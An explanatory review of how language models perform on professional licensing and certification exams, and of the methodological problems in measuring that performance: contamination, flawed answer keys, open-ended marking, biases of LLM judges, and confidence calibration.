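The Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers, consists of multiple-choice questions, essays and practical tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that early studies found GPT-4 beat the average human candidate on the multiple-choice part. Katz and co-authors reported that it passed the whole exam, and a high percentile soon became the best-known part of the result. Martínez challenged that percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2025). Both the pass and the percentile depend on how examiners mark and scale the written parts, but the percentile also depends on which candidates GPT-4 is compared with.

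An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 people take a bar exam in winter and another 1,000 take it in summer. Of these, 600 in winter and 200 in summer are retaking the exam after failing it. A model passes, scoring higher than 90% of the people retaking the exam and 65% of those taking it for the first time. In summer, 600 people pass.

| Comparison group | Candidates | Outscored by the model | Percentile |
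|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in winter | 1,000 | 800 | 80th |
| Everyone in summer | 1,000 | 700 | 70th |
| First-time candidates in summer | 800 | 520 | 65th |
| Candidates who passed in summer | 600 | 300 | 50th |

The last row follows from the second, because a model that passes has outscored all 400 people who failed. All four percentiles are correctly calculated from the same score, but none shows how many of the model's answers were wrong. The last percentile is the most relevant to somebody choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer, since only people who pass may practise.

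Some later research compares models with the top human score. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) did this for Indian law exams, including two that select judges in Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top candidates by an average of 19.8 marks on the lower judicial exam and 25.3 on the higher one. GPT-5 Chat matched the top candidates on the lower exam and beat them by 5.3 marks on the higher one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of model behind the original ChatGPT, scored almost 77 marks below the top candidates on the lower exam.

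Patent law has been harder, at least for the previous generation of models. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) tested thirteen models on twelve yearly patent attorney exams. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on ten of the exams and averaged 82%, but its scores ranged from 80% in 2012 to 95% in 2013, mostly because some years had more questions with several parts. None of the models solved the first question of the 2024 exam, which had four nested statements.

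Bar exam scores for 2026 models are hard to find. Developers of legal AI now tend to report results on tests that resemble legal work instead. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in the Thomson Reuters report *Thomson*, compared ten models on tasks such as reading contracts and legal research. On a set of tax questions, the models scored between 82.8% and 88.7%. Such tests may well be more useful to a law firm, but they have no pass mark, so a lay reader will find the scores harder to interpret.

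### Accountancy and finance

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme certifies investment analysts through exams at three levels. On mock exams in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% at Level I and GPT-5 scored 94.3% at Level II. All the reasoning models (those trained to write out their working) passed all three levels. The multiple-choice questions at Level III were harder, and the best score on them was 86.4%.

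Reasoning at length before answering probably accounts for much of the progress. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), the reasoning model o1 scored 89.3% on CFA Level II questions, while GPT-4o, which answers more directly, scored 59.6%. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* concludes that the newer models surpass the expertise required of entry-level and mid-level analysts, but mock exam results are not enough to support that conclusion.

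GPT-4o scored between 53.6% and 55.3% at each of the three levels of India's chartered accountancy exams in *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025). A human candidate with its marks would still fail, because candidates need 40% on each paper as well as 50% across a group of papers. *AI-Enabled Question-Answering for Chartered Accountancy* (2026) gives GPT-4o's scores on the same questions paper by paper, and they include 20% on two Intermediate papers and 33% on one Final paper. Judging by the scores, many of the papers appear to have only about fifteen questions, so a single question can change a result by nearly seven points.

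Results for recent frontier models are also hard to find for the CPA exam, which American accountants must pass to get a licence. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) built a set of questions from the exam, covering 70 financial concepts, to find out which concepts a model has mastered, since a single overall score cannot show this.

### Software testing

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board certifies software testers. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) tested each of 60 models on 1,171 questions from 30 of the board's sample exams. The exams range from foundation to expert level, and the pass mark is 65%. The researchers left out the essay questions in the expert exams and told the models to reply only with the chosen option. On questions with two right options, a model that found only one earned half the marks.

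Only Gemini 3 Flash and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed all 30 exams. Another version of GPT-5 passed 29 and narrowly failed the exam on testing gambling software. It scored 64.2% and the August version scored 67.5%, a difference of little more than one question on the 40-question exam. GPT-5.2, a later model, passed 27, as did Nemotron-Nano, the best open model. Some of the smallest open models passed none.

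Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30 exams and had the highest overall score, answering 87% of questions correctly. It was right on 98% of the questions that require recalling a term, but on 81% of those that require analysing a situation.

The sample exams and their answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. To test for this, Ul Haq and Cabot took the two models that had passed every exam and chose 87 questions that each had answered correctly. They altered these questions in six ways, producing 515 altered questions per model, and had a certified software tester check that the meaning was unchanged. GPT-5 answered 93.6% of the altered questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5%.

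| Change to the question | GPT-5 errors | Gemini 3 Flash errors |
|---|---|---|
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options in a different order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced by irrelevant ones, plus "none of the above" | 12 | 8 |

(The published breakdown leaves one of Gemini's 44 errors unaccounted for.)

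The altered questions came only from those the model had already answered correctly, so scores started at 100% and fell by 6.4 points for GPT-5 and 8.5 for Gemini. Gemini's 91.5% on these questions therefore doesn't show that rewording improved on its 87% on the original exams. Scores also couldn't rise, because the questions the model had got wrong were left out. Some of the drop may be due to inconsistency. GPT-5 doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, which is why the researchers ran it three times on the original exams. Asking the unaltered questions again would show how many errors the rewording itself caused.

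Both models correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose options had been reordered. A model that had memorized only the letter of each correct answer should do badly on these questions, so the results count against this simplest kind of memorization.

### Questions the model has seen before

Rewording questions is one way to check for contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked their medical questions another way. They showed the model only the answer options and asked it to write the missing question. A second model then judged whether the result matched the original. When tested, the second model accepted 119 of 120 paraphrased questions and rejected all 156 mismatched ones.

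Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. The models may have seen these questions before, since nobody can guess a detailed case about a particular patient by chance, but the options are sometimes distinctive enough to suggest what the question was. The models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. If a quarter of the questions are familiar and familiarity raises accuracy on them by 7.4 points, it adds about two points to the overall score.

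This estimate could be too high or too low. Easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, which would make familiarity seem more helpful than it is. But a model may also have seen a question without being able to reproduce it. An older test hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier research in which GPT-4 did this word for word in 57% of cases on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions.

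The cleanest control is an exam written after the model was trained, such as the latest Spanish residency exam, which Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues included. This works only for a while, because the next generation of models may train on that exam too.

### Clues in the options

A test-taker who doesn't know the answer can guess, rule out implausible options or notice which one stands out. Researchers can check whether a model does more than guess by showing it the options without the question. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 such tests, by up to 33 percentage points.

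Their own study covers 21 models and more than 38,000 questions from exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. In some questions, they replaced the right option with "None of the answers is correct", so that a model that picks the most plausible remaining option gets the question wrong. In others, they removed options such as "answers C and D are correct" and required the model to select every right answer and no wrong one. They also made some questions open-ended. Together, these changes lowered the score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, by 28.4 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

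A drop of that size shows how much the format helps, but the loss of clues doesn't explain all of it. Finding every right answer in a list is harder than choosing one, even for somebody who knows the subject, so a doctor might lose marks too. The Polish study has no human scores on the altered questions. It also changed the questions more drastically than the software testing study, where the models lost less than ten points.

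The prompt can distort scores too. Lasik and colleagues compared how often models chose each letter with how often that letter was right. When the instructions contained a sample answer, the models were biased towards the letter in the sample. Ul Haq and Cabot shuffled the options, which can also expose a preference for particular letters or positions.

### Wrong answer keys

Exam scores are reliable only if the answer key is right. When the key is wrong, a model loses a mark for answering correctly and may gain one for repeating a common mistake.

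Agreement between models can help identify questions where the answer key may be wrong. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all twelve models in the main comparison missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same option. One question asks whether the Barthel index alone is enough to assess how stroke patients are doing. All twelve models answered no, but the answer in the key is yes. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used the same method, came to distrust their key for the 2017 Spanish paper, and left that year out of their main results.

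Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is a reason to recheck the answer key but doesn't prove it wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 review the 107 questions, and it judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Claude may share the other models' mistakes, so a review by human specialists would have been more convincing. If the audit is roughly right, though, problems with the key account for about two points of the marks that models lost on these medical tests. Removing all 125 questions that the audit flagged in total left the twelve models in the same order, so correcting the key would not have helped anyone choose a model.

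Other questions have a defensible answer key that an expert might still dispute. All 60 models in the software testing study missed 15 questions, many of which ask for the "best" of several reasonable answers. One asks for a typical input device for games and offers a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The keyed answer is the touch screen, though many people who play games would have chosen the joystick.

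### Images and language

In 2023, Huh had to describe the pictures and graphs in the parasitology exam because ChatGPT could not see them, which may have made those questions harder or easier. Many current models accept images, but a good score on questions with images doesn't prove that the model used them. Kimi K2.6, which received the images, and GLM-5.1, which works only with text, both earned 111 points on the image questions in the 2026 Japanese licensing exam. Either the written case was often enough to answer the question, or other differences between the models offset the benefit of seeing the images. Testing the same model with the right image, with no image and with an image from another question can separate these explanations. In the Spanish study, accuracy hardly changed across these conditions.

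Reporting accuracy separately for each type of question is a useful first step. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) does this for text, tables and figures in an engineering-related certificate with a typical pass mark of 70%. If few questions contain figures, a model can score well overall even if it does badly on them. In the software testing exams, for example, 31 of the 1,171 questions contained an image, and one small model described a picture instead of answering.

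Language can lower a score in two ways. A model may understand the subject but handle Polish less well than English, or it may lack knowledge that is mostly written down in the local language. Huh suspected the second when ChatGPT missed questions about parasites in Korea. Giving a model the same questions in two languages tests for the first. Lasik and colleagues could do this with Poland's final exams for doctors and dentists, which are also published in English. The specialist exams had no English version, so the drops of 28.4 and 31 points don't come from the same set of questions, and the difference between them may not be due to language. Translated exams can't test for missing local knowledge, which requires questions about local rules or diseases, with scores reported separately.

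### What a high score means to a non-expert

A learner who switches from a model that scores 61% to one that scores 95% will see far fewer wrong answers, even if two or three percentage points of the gain come from questions familiar to the model. GPT-5.6 Luna still got 68 of the 1,273 US licensing questions wrong.

Models with similar scores don't all make the same mistakes. The four best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study were within about 1.5 points of one another overall, but they disagreed on 445 of the 3,076 questions. A learner who chooses one of them over another will see about as many wrong answers, but on partly different questions. If a model scores 95%, he should expect about five errors in every hundred answers to similar questions, but he can't tell from the score which answers are wrong.

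## Open-ended answers and the problem of marking them

People who ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease usually don't give it answer options, so the model has to write its own answer and someone has to decide whether it is right. Models score much lower when they have to write their own answers than on multiple-choice questions, partly because they know less than their multiple-choice scores suggest and partly because of how researchers convert the questions to open-ended form and mark the answers.

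### Why writing an answer is harder

A candidate answering a multiple-choice question only needs to know enough to tell the right option from the others. A miscalculation often gives a result that isn't on the list, so the candidate knows to try again. The options also show how precise the answer must be. If they include both "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes", the candidate can see that "diabetes" isn't specific enough.

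Written answers are also harder to mark. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) distinguishes short answers, such as a drug dose, from longer open-ended ones. A marker can compare a dose with the correct figure, but a correct paragraph can be worded in more ways than an answer key can list.

A written answer can also be partly right. Suppose the depreciation question from the first section had no options and was worth four marks: one for the 20% straight-line rate, one for doubling it, one for applying the result to the full $50,000 and one for the answer of $20,000. The model's $18,000 answer would earn two of the four marks. It would earn nothing as a multiple-choice answer, or from a marker who could only mark it right or wrong. A model could therefore earn 60% of the marks on an essay paper without getting any answer entirely right, so its score is not comparable with 60% accuracy on short questions.

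### The same questions without the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal compared the two formats by removing the answer options from 2,576 of their medical questions. The average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the drop was statistically significant for every model. GPT-5.6 Luna still scored highest, though its score also fell sharply. The smaller models fell further behind the larger ones, and models with medical training seemed to depend more on the options than general models did.

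The loss of lucky guesses explains little of this drop. With four options, a model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score 82.3%, so removing the guesses would lower its score by only about six points. Most of the other 25 points must come from partial knowledge that was enough to pick an option, from questions that make less sense without their options, or from strict marking.

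The drop in accuracy when answer options are removed varies with the material. In *ROUNDS* (2026), models gave the right diagnosis 76.9% of the time with options and 57.0% without them. On one set of dermatology questions, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, lost 54 points on that set but only 16.6 on questions from the US licensing exam. GPT-5 mini scored 100% on another dermatology set with options but 84.8% without them.

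Lasik and colleagues were more selective in their study of Polish medical exams. They made a question open-ended only if a candidate could answer it from its text alone, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro mark the answers. The drops of 28.4 and 31 points in the previous section come only from their other changes to the questions. The table shows the results for the best model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B.

| Exam | All questions, multiple choice | Converted questions, open-ended |
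|---|---|---|
| Doctors' final exam, Polish | 87.1% | 68.0% |
| Doctors' final exam, English | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| Dentists' final exam, Polish | 71.0% | 53.5% |
| Dentists' final exam, English | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Specialist exams for doctors and dentists | 72.2% | 52.8% |
| Specialist exams for laboratory diagnosticians | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| Specialist exams for pharmacists | 61.6% | 76.2% |
| Average of the seven | 75.1% | 63.1% |

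The 12-point difference between the averages is only a rough guide to the effect of the format, because the first column covers every question and the second covers only those that could be answered without options. Lasik and colleagues don't give a separate multiple-choice score for the converted questions. The pharmacists' exams seem to go against the trend, but judging by the scores, only 21 of the open-ended questions came from them. Medical training didn't help the models much, as the best medically trained model averaged 46.5% on the open-ended questions, almost the same as the best Polish-language model. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which would probably have done better.

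Even careful conversion to open-ended form can change a question's meaning. Some of the Polish questions ask which statement is false. Without the options, the models made up false statements, which answered the question as worded but did not match the key. A marker who follows the key will count these answers as errors, so some of the drop in accuracy will be due to the conversion.

Marking is also one reason why comparisons of the two formats are scarce. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) tested 15 models on 90 questions from four statistics exams, from high school to doctoral level. On the 73 multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 54.8% (Gemini 2.0) to 78.1% (Grok 4.3). The other 17 required short written answers, which people must mark against a set of criteria. The researchers have not done this yet, so the study has no accuracy figure for the written format.

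### German clinical questions marked by doctors

Ten doctors marked the answers in a much larger study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). The questions came from digital flashcards that German medical students use to revise for their second state exam. Each card has a sentence with one missing term, which the model must supply. Five models answered 26,598 of these cards, and the researchers selected 3,800 for marking.

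The researchers selected the questions by whether any of the five models had reproduced the reference answer exactly. At least one model had done so for 760 questions, and none had for the other 3,040. The researchers expected the second group to contain more wrong answers and more right answers worded differently from the reference, and deliberately made it four times as large.

All ten doctors marked the answers to 200 questions. Two doctors marked each of the remaining answers, and a tenth doctor marked those on which the two disagreed. The doctors could see the reference answer but could accept different wording. If the reference was "vitamin K", they accepted the chemical name phylloquinone under the guidelines but rejected "fat-soluble vitamins" as too vague. They marked any answer containing a medical error as wrong and gave no partial credit. They reached a majority verdict on all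 but 2% of the answers.

| Model | All questions | Some model matched the reference | No model matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 92.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 76.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 63.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 28.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.8% | 25.6% | 15.9% |

The last two columns compare groups of questions, not individual answers. The 92.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash includes questions where another model matched the reference but Gemini did not. A match is partly a sign that the question was easy, since 27% of the questions that the doctors considered easiest had a match, compared with 10% of the hardest. Gemini's accuracy was 75.9% on the easiest questions and 47.3% on the hardest.

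These figures don't measure the models' accuracy on German exam questions in general. The researchers chose so many questions without a match that the overall scores are probably lower than they would be on the full set of cards. Gemini's accuracy on the full set should lie between 59% and 92%, depending on how common matches are. The five models were also small or fast, and the researchers ran them in December 2025 with as little reasoning as possible. Philipp and colleagues did not test the same questions with answer options, so their study doesn't show how much harder the written format was.

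### Essays in public health, finance and law

Longer answers show more of a candidate's reasoning but leave more to the marker's judgement. In an early study, *ChatGPT sits the DFPH exam*, markers graded ChatGPT's answers to the first paper of the United Kingdom's diploma exam in public health. ChatGPT would have reached the pass mark on three of four occasions. It did best on research methods and was more likely to fall well short on sociology, policy, health economics and management, where candidates often have to apply principles to a real situation. The markers found it very difficult to tell its answers from those of human candidates. Learners are unlikely to recognise a model's style if examiners cannot, though the examiners could still mark the content.

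Level III, the top level of the CFA exams, combines multiple-choice questions with short essays. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) evaluated 23 models on mock versions of it. The best models had similar multiple-choice scores, but their essay scores varied considerably. Many of them passed, whether a language model or a CFA-qualified human expert marked the essays. The pass mark was an average of 65% across the two parts, so a model with 85% on the multiple-choice questions needed only 45% on the essays.

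*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* used a language model, o4-mini, as the only marker for the Level III essays. The paper warns that such markers tend to favour long, thorough-sounding answers and may overlook subtle errors in logic. It treats its essay scores as approximations until qualified analysts have checked them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* avoided the problem by using only the multiple-choice part of Level III, so its results don't measure how well models write the essays.

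Most older collections of legal questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false. *LEXam* (2025) drew on 340 law exams covering Swiss, EU and international law, and many of its questions require long written answers. For each of these, it supplies a reference answer, and the marking is done by a language model that legal experts helped to adjust. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses the English-language questions from *LEXam* in a test of confidence measures, and asks models for a structured legal analysis like a student's exam answer. Two good lawyers could analyse the same case differently, so a model's score on such questions depends on how the marker treats a sound argument that differs from the reference.

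### Comparing answers with a reference

The cheapest way to mark a written answer is exact matching, where a program accepts only answers identical to a reference answer. In the German study, exact matching would give every model a score of zero on the questions where no model reproduced the reference, although the doctors accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to them. Those accepted answers make up about 1,750 of the 2,450 that Gemini got right in the whole study, so exact matching would have failed at least 71% of its right answers. The proportion is this high partly because the researchers chose so many questions of this kind.

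In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared exact matching with human marking on general-knowledge questions. Human markers accepted 115 of 141 answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of those 115 but accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. Some of the 48 were paraphrases, and in other cases the list of reference answers was incomplete or partly wrong. A looser rule, accepting any answer that contains the reference answer, reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

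An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can recognise a paraphrase. Feng and colleagues tested several markers on a new set of answers from older systems, including ChatGPT. Human markers looked up the facts to decide which answers were right. The table's first column shows how much credit right answers lost on average, and the second shows how much wrong answers gained.

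| Marker | Credit lost by right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 82% | 1% |
| Answer contains the reference | 28% | 6% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 15% | 40% |
| LLM judge that sees the references | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm, an LLM judge that also sees retrieved facts | 8% | 7% |

The judge that was given only the references was still too strict, because the references left out some correct answers. About 30% of the answers that the original dataset had labelled wrong were factually right. Feng and colleagues' FactForm accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks it against a short note based on Wikipedia. It looks up the evidence before it considers the answer, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot influence the search. FactForm had the lowest error overall, but it gave wrong answers more credit than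 the simpler judge did. It may also work less well on professional exams, since Wikipedia is a better source for general knowledge than for drug interactions or filing deadlines.

### Where doctors and LLM judges disagree

Human examiners don't always agree with each other. On the 200 German questions that all ten doctors marked, pairs of doctors gave the same verdict on 84% of the answers on average. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which researchers remove with Cohen's kappa:

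kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is zero when two markers agree only as often as chance would predict, and one when they always agree. The average kappa for the German doctors was 0.61.

Lasik and colleagues used kappa to compare their judge with medical experts on 743 Polish answers. The experts accepted 220 of them and the judge accepted 270. Two markers who accepted answers at random at those rates would agree about 56% of the time. The kappa was 0.65, which implies that the experts and the judge agreed on about 84% of the answers. It also implies that the judge accepted roughly 83 answers that the experts had rejected, and rejected about 33 that they had accepted. These errors partly cancel out, but the models' accuracy is still 36% by the judge's marks, compared with 30% by the experts'.

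To find out why markers disagree, a senior doctor reviewed cases in which one human expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven LLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The doctor excluded three cases because the official answer was out of date, and looked for recurring features in the other 71.

| Feature of the answer | Expert rejected, all judges accepted | Expert accepted, all judges rejected |
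|---|---|---|
| Expected point present, but with an error in unnecessary extra material | 14 | 0 |
| Medical term that does not exist | 12 | 2 |
| Misspelt medical term | 9 | 1 |
| Real medical term used with the wrong meaning | 3 | 1 |
| Less detail than the official answer | 4 | 8 |
| Valid answer to a different reading of the question | 1 | 19 |

(Some answers had more than one of these features, and others had none.)

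The judges mainly checked for the expected answer. If it was there, they tended to overlook errors elsewhere in the text, including invented terms that combined Polish with English or Latin. They also tended to reject reasonable answers that didn't match the expected one. The overlooked errors matter to a learner, who reads the whole answer and may remember the part that is wrong.

The researchers selected only cases where the markers disagreed, so the table shows how they disagree but not how often. Twenty-eight of the 71 cases came from an expert whose marks on control questions differed from everyone else's. Without that expert's cases, the first row stays the same and the experts rejected 10 of 11 answers with invented terms. The last row shrinks from 20 cases to seven, so there is less evidence that the judges tend to reject valid alternatives than that they tend to overlook errors.

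Short answers leave less room for such errors, and LLM judges did better in the German study. Philipp and colleagues found that each doctor agreed with the majority of the other nine 88.3% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine LLM judges, agreed with the majority of all ten doctors on 87.8% of answers. The weakest, Gemma 3 4B, agreed on 69.2%.

The German study also tested whether judges favour their own answers. It compared the marks each model gave its own answers with the marks that models from other families gave the same answers. Four of the five models gave themselves higher marks, by between 8 and 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B marked itself about four points lower. Judges also usually favoured answers from other models in their own family. Gemini 2.5 Flash was only about nine points more accurate than GPT-5 Nano, so a biased judge could reverse the ranking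 of two models that close.

Doctors sometimes declined to mark an answer because they lacked the expertise. The typical doctor did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine LLM judges declined at most about 0.5% of the time, and the two that agreed best with the doctors never did. Researchers therefore can't rely on the judge to identify doubtful cases for a doctor to check. Studies that use a single judge without checking it against experts may have all these weaknesses. LLM judges also marked the answers in Akimitsu's study of graduate economics problems.

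### How a marking error can reverse a conclusion

Marking errors can distort tests of confidence measures as well as accuracy scores. Researchers test a confidence measure by checking whether high confidence goes with right answers, so a wrong mark can make a good measure look bad. Feng and colleagues found an example of this in the study where exact matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers.

Two models answered the questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers considered using the stated confidence as it was, adjusting it to fit the models' past accuracy, or giving every answer the same confidence. They marked the past answers by exact matching and chose the method with the lowest Brier score for each model and set of questions. On the 141 test answers, accuracy was 48% by exact matching but 82% according to the human markers. Methods fitted to the exact-match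 marks therefore greatly underestimated the models' reliability.

In one example, the model stated 100% confidence in its answer, and the adjustment lowered this to 72%. The answer was right, but its wording did not match the reference answer.

| Marker | Squared error of stated confidence (100%) | Squared error of adjusted confidence (72%) | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (right) | 0 | 0.08 | Stated |
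| Exact matching (wrong) | 1 | 0.52 | Adjusted |

Feng and colleagues derive a formula for the total effect of such errors when comparing two methods, A and B. Here *D* is the Brier score of A minus that of B, and each mark is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

*D* with the marker's marks − *D* with human marks = −2 × average of [(confidence under A − confidence under B) × (marker's mark − human mark)]

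If A is the adjusted confidence and B the stated confidence, this answer contributes −2 × (0.72 − 1) × (0 − 1) = −0.56. A lower Brier score is better, so the error favours A, the less confident method. A marking error has no effect if both methods give the answer the same confidence. In this study, all the errors of exact matching were right answers marked wrong. Each one favoured whichever method had less confidence in the answer, so they did not cancel out, as random errors in both directions largely might.

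With the same answers and confidence figures, the chosen methods beat the models' stated confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score under exact matching, but were worse by 0.103 under human marking. If a system showed users only answers with at least 80% confidence, the chosen methods would have withheld 57 more right answers per 100 than the stated confidence did, and about eight more wrong ones.

The effect was much smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 255 new questions. An adjusted method again ranked above the stated confidence under exact matching, but it was only 0.017 behind when humans marked the answers, a difference that could be due to chance. LLM judges that could consult retrieved facts corrected the exact-matching ranking on these questions, but judges that saw only the reference answers did not.

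## Whether models signal that an answer may be wrong

A learner who can't judge the content of an answer could still avoid many errors if the model showed which answers to doubt. It could do this through the probabilities it computes, a percentage it gives on request, or a word such as "probably" in the answer. On exam questions, the probabilities and percentages usually help somewhat in identifying wrong answers, while the answer's ordinary wording helps very little. Many wrong answers still come with a high probability or percentage.

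### Four open models on the Spanish residency exam

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave their four open models 1,552 questions from the 2018 to 2025 editions of the Spanish residency exam, known as the MIR, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. The models have 8 to 27 billion parameters and are small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware.

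| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | AUROC | Right answers in the least confident tenth | Share of all errors in that tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 98.8% | 0.80 | 38.7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 97.2% | 0.80 | 44.5% | 23% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 94.1% | 0.80 | 36.8% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 91.3% | 0.76 | 30.3% | 18% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.)

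All four models were badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.21 and 0.29. Gemma-3-27B had an average confidence of almost 99% but got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong. Its score on the 2023 exam would still have placed it around 1,600th in the country, high enough to choose from 43 of the 45 specialties.

The confidence figures were poor estimates of the chance that an answer was right, but they were useful for ranking answers, with an AUROC of about 0.80. Most were above 90%. In all but one of the groups large enough to measure, fewer than half of the answers with confidence below 90% were right, so an answer with 85% confidence was probably wrong.

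The last column shows how much this ranking would help someone with time to check only a few answers. Checking the least confident tenth of Gemma-3-27B's answers would uncover a quarter of its errors, while checking the same number at random would uncover about a tenth.

Memorized questions don't seem to explain the high confidence. On the 2025 exam, held after all four models were released, accuracy was one to five points higher than on the older exams, and average confidence was nearly the same.

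*TCMQA* (2026), a study of traditional Chinese medicine, also found that accuracy rose with confidence in every model family it tested. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3.5-9B were similarly accurate, but the gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers was 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because the two models spread their confidence over different ranges and a wider range produces a bigger gap, a problem that AUROC would avoid.

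The signal also varies by subject. Sychev and colleagues tested how well entropy predicted the errors of four older models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 in biology, from 0.55 to 0.77 in health and from 0.50 to 0.69 in law. It was lower for questions that needed a lot of reasoning. The signal may therefore be weaker on a bar exam than the Spanish results suggest.

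### Why leaving blanks never paid

The exam gives three points for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for a blank, so answering breaks even at 25% accuracy. Even the models' least confident answers were right more often than that, so leaving them blank would have lowered the models' scores. Out of every 100 answers from Gemma-3-27B, the ten with the lowest confidence include about four right ones and six wrong ones, which together earn about five and a half points.

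Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tried removing, after the fact, the tenth of each model's answers in which it was least confident. This lowered the score in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and exam. But a model that left blank all the questions it would have got wrong, and no others, would have gained the equivalent of 8 to 13 extra right answers per 100 questions.

The result therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the models. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, the break-even point would be 50%. Gemma-3-27B's ten least confident answers would then lose about two points, so a model with the same confidence figures would do better to leave them blank. A doctor who acts on a wrong recommendation may do far more harm than a lost exam point, so the ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong could matter a great deal in a hospital,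 even though it gained no points on the exam.

Medical training did not improve this ability. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training, had an AUROC only 0.002 higher than Gemma's, well within the margin of error. Its average confidence was 4.7 points lower and its accuracy 2.3 points lower. Because confidence fell by more than accuracy, the ECE improved by 0.026. The drop in accuracy was equivalent to losing about three right answers per 100 questions. On the 2025 exam alone, the two models were about equally accurate and MedGemma's advantage in ECE was larger, but a single exam is weak evidence.

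### Right answers with wrong reasons

A right answer can still come with a false explanation. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested how often this happened on 108 questions for which doctors had published comments about the individual options. They asked each model to explain in one sentence why it accepted or rejected each option. An LLM judge, Llama-3.3-70B, then compared these explanations with the doctors' comments.

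When a model answered correctly, the judge found that it had rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason in 38% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 19% for Qwen3-14B, 15% for MedGemma-27B and 13% for Gemma-3-27B. One question describes a former smoker with newly clubbed fingertips, and the answer is lung cancer. MedGemma chose it, but rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, and the doctor ruled it out because it would not cause clubbing so suddenly.

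A student who read that explanation would get the question right but learn something false. Confidence was no lower for right answers with unsound reasons than for those with sound ones, so it could not be used to identify the unsound explanations. Even a well-calibrated confidence figure on a multiple-choice question applies only to the chosen option, not to what the model writes about the other options.

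These percentages may be too high. No doctor checked the judge's marks, and the judge sometimes misread reasons that involved a double negative. On one question about kidney disease, this led it to mark three of the four models' reasons as wrong, although at least one agreed with the doctor's. Each percentage is also based on only 60 to 79 right answers.

Asking for reasons also lowered accuracy. Gemma-3-27B got 77% of the 108 questions right when it replied with only an option number, but 62% when it had to give a reason for every option. The other three models lost four or five points. Confidence measured when a model gives only an option number may therefore not apply to the explained answers that learners usually read.

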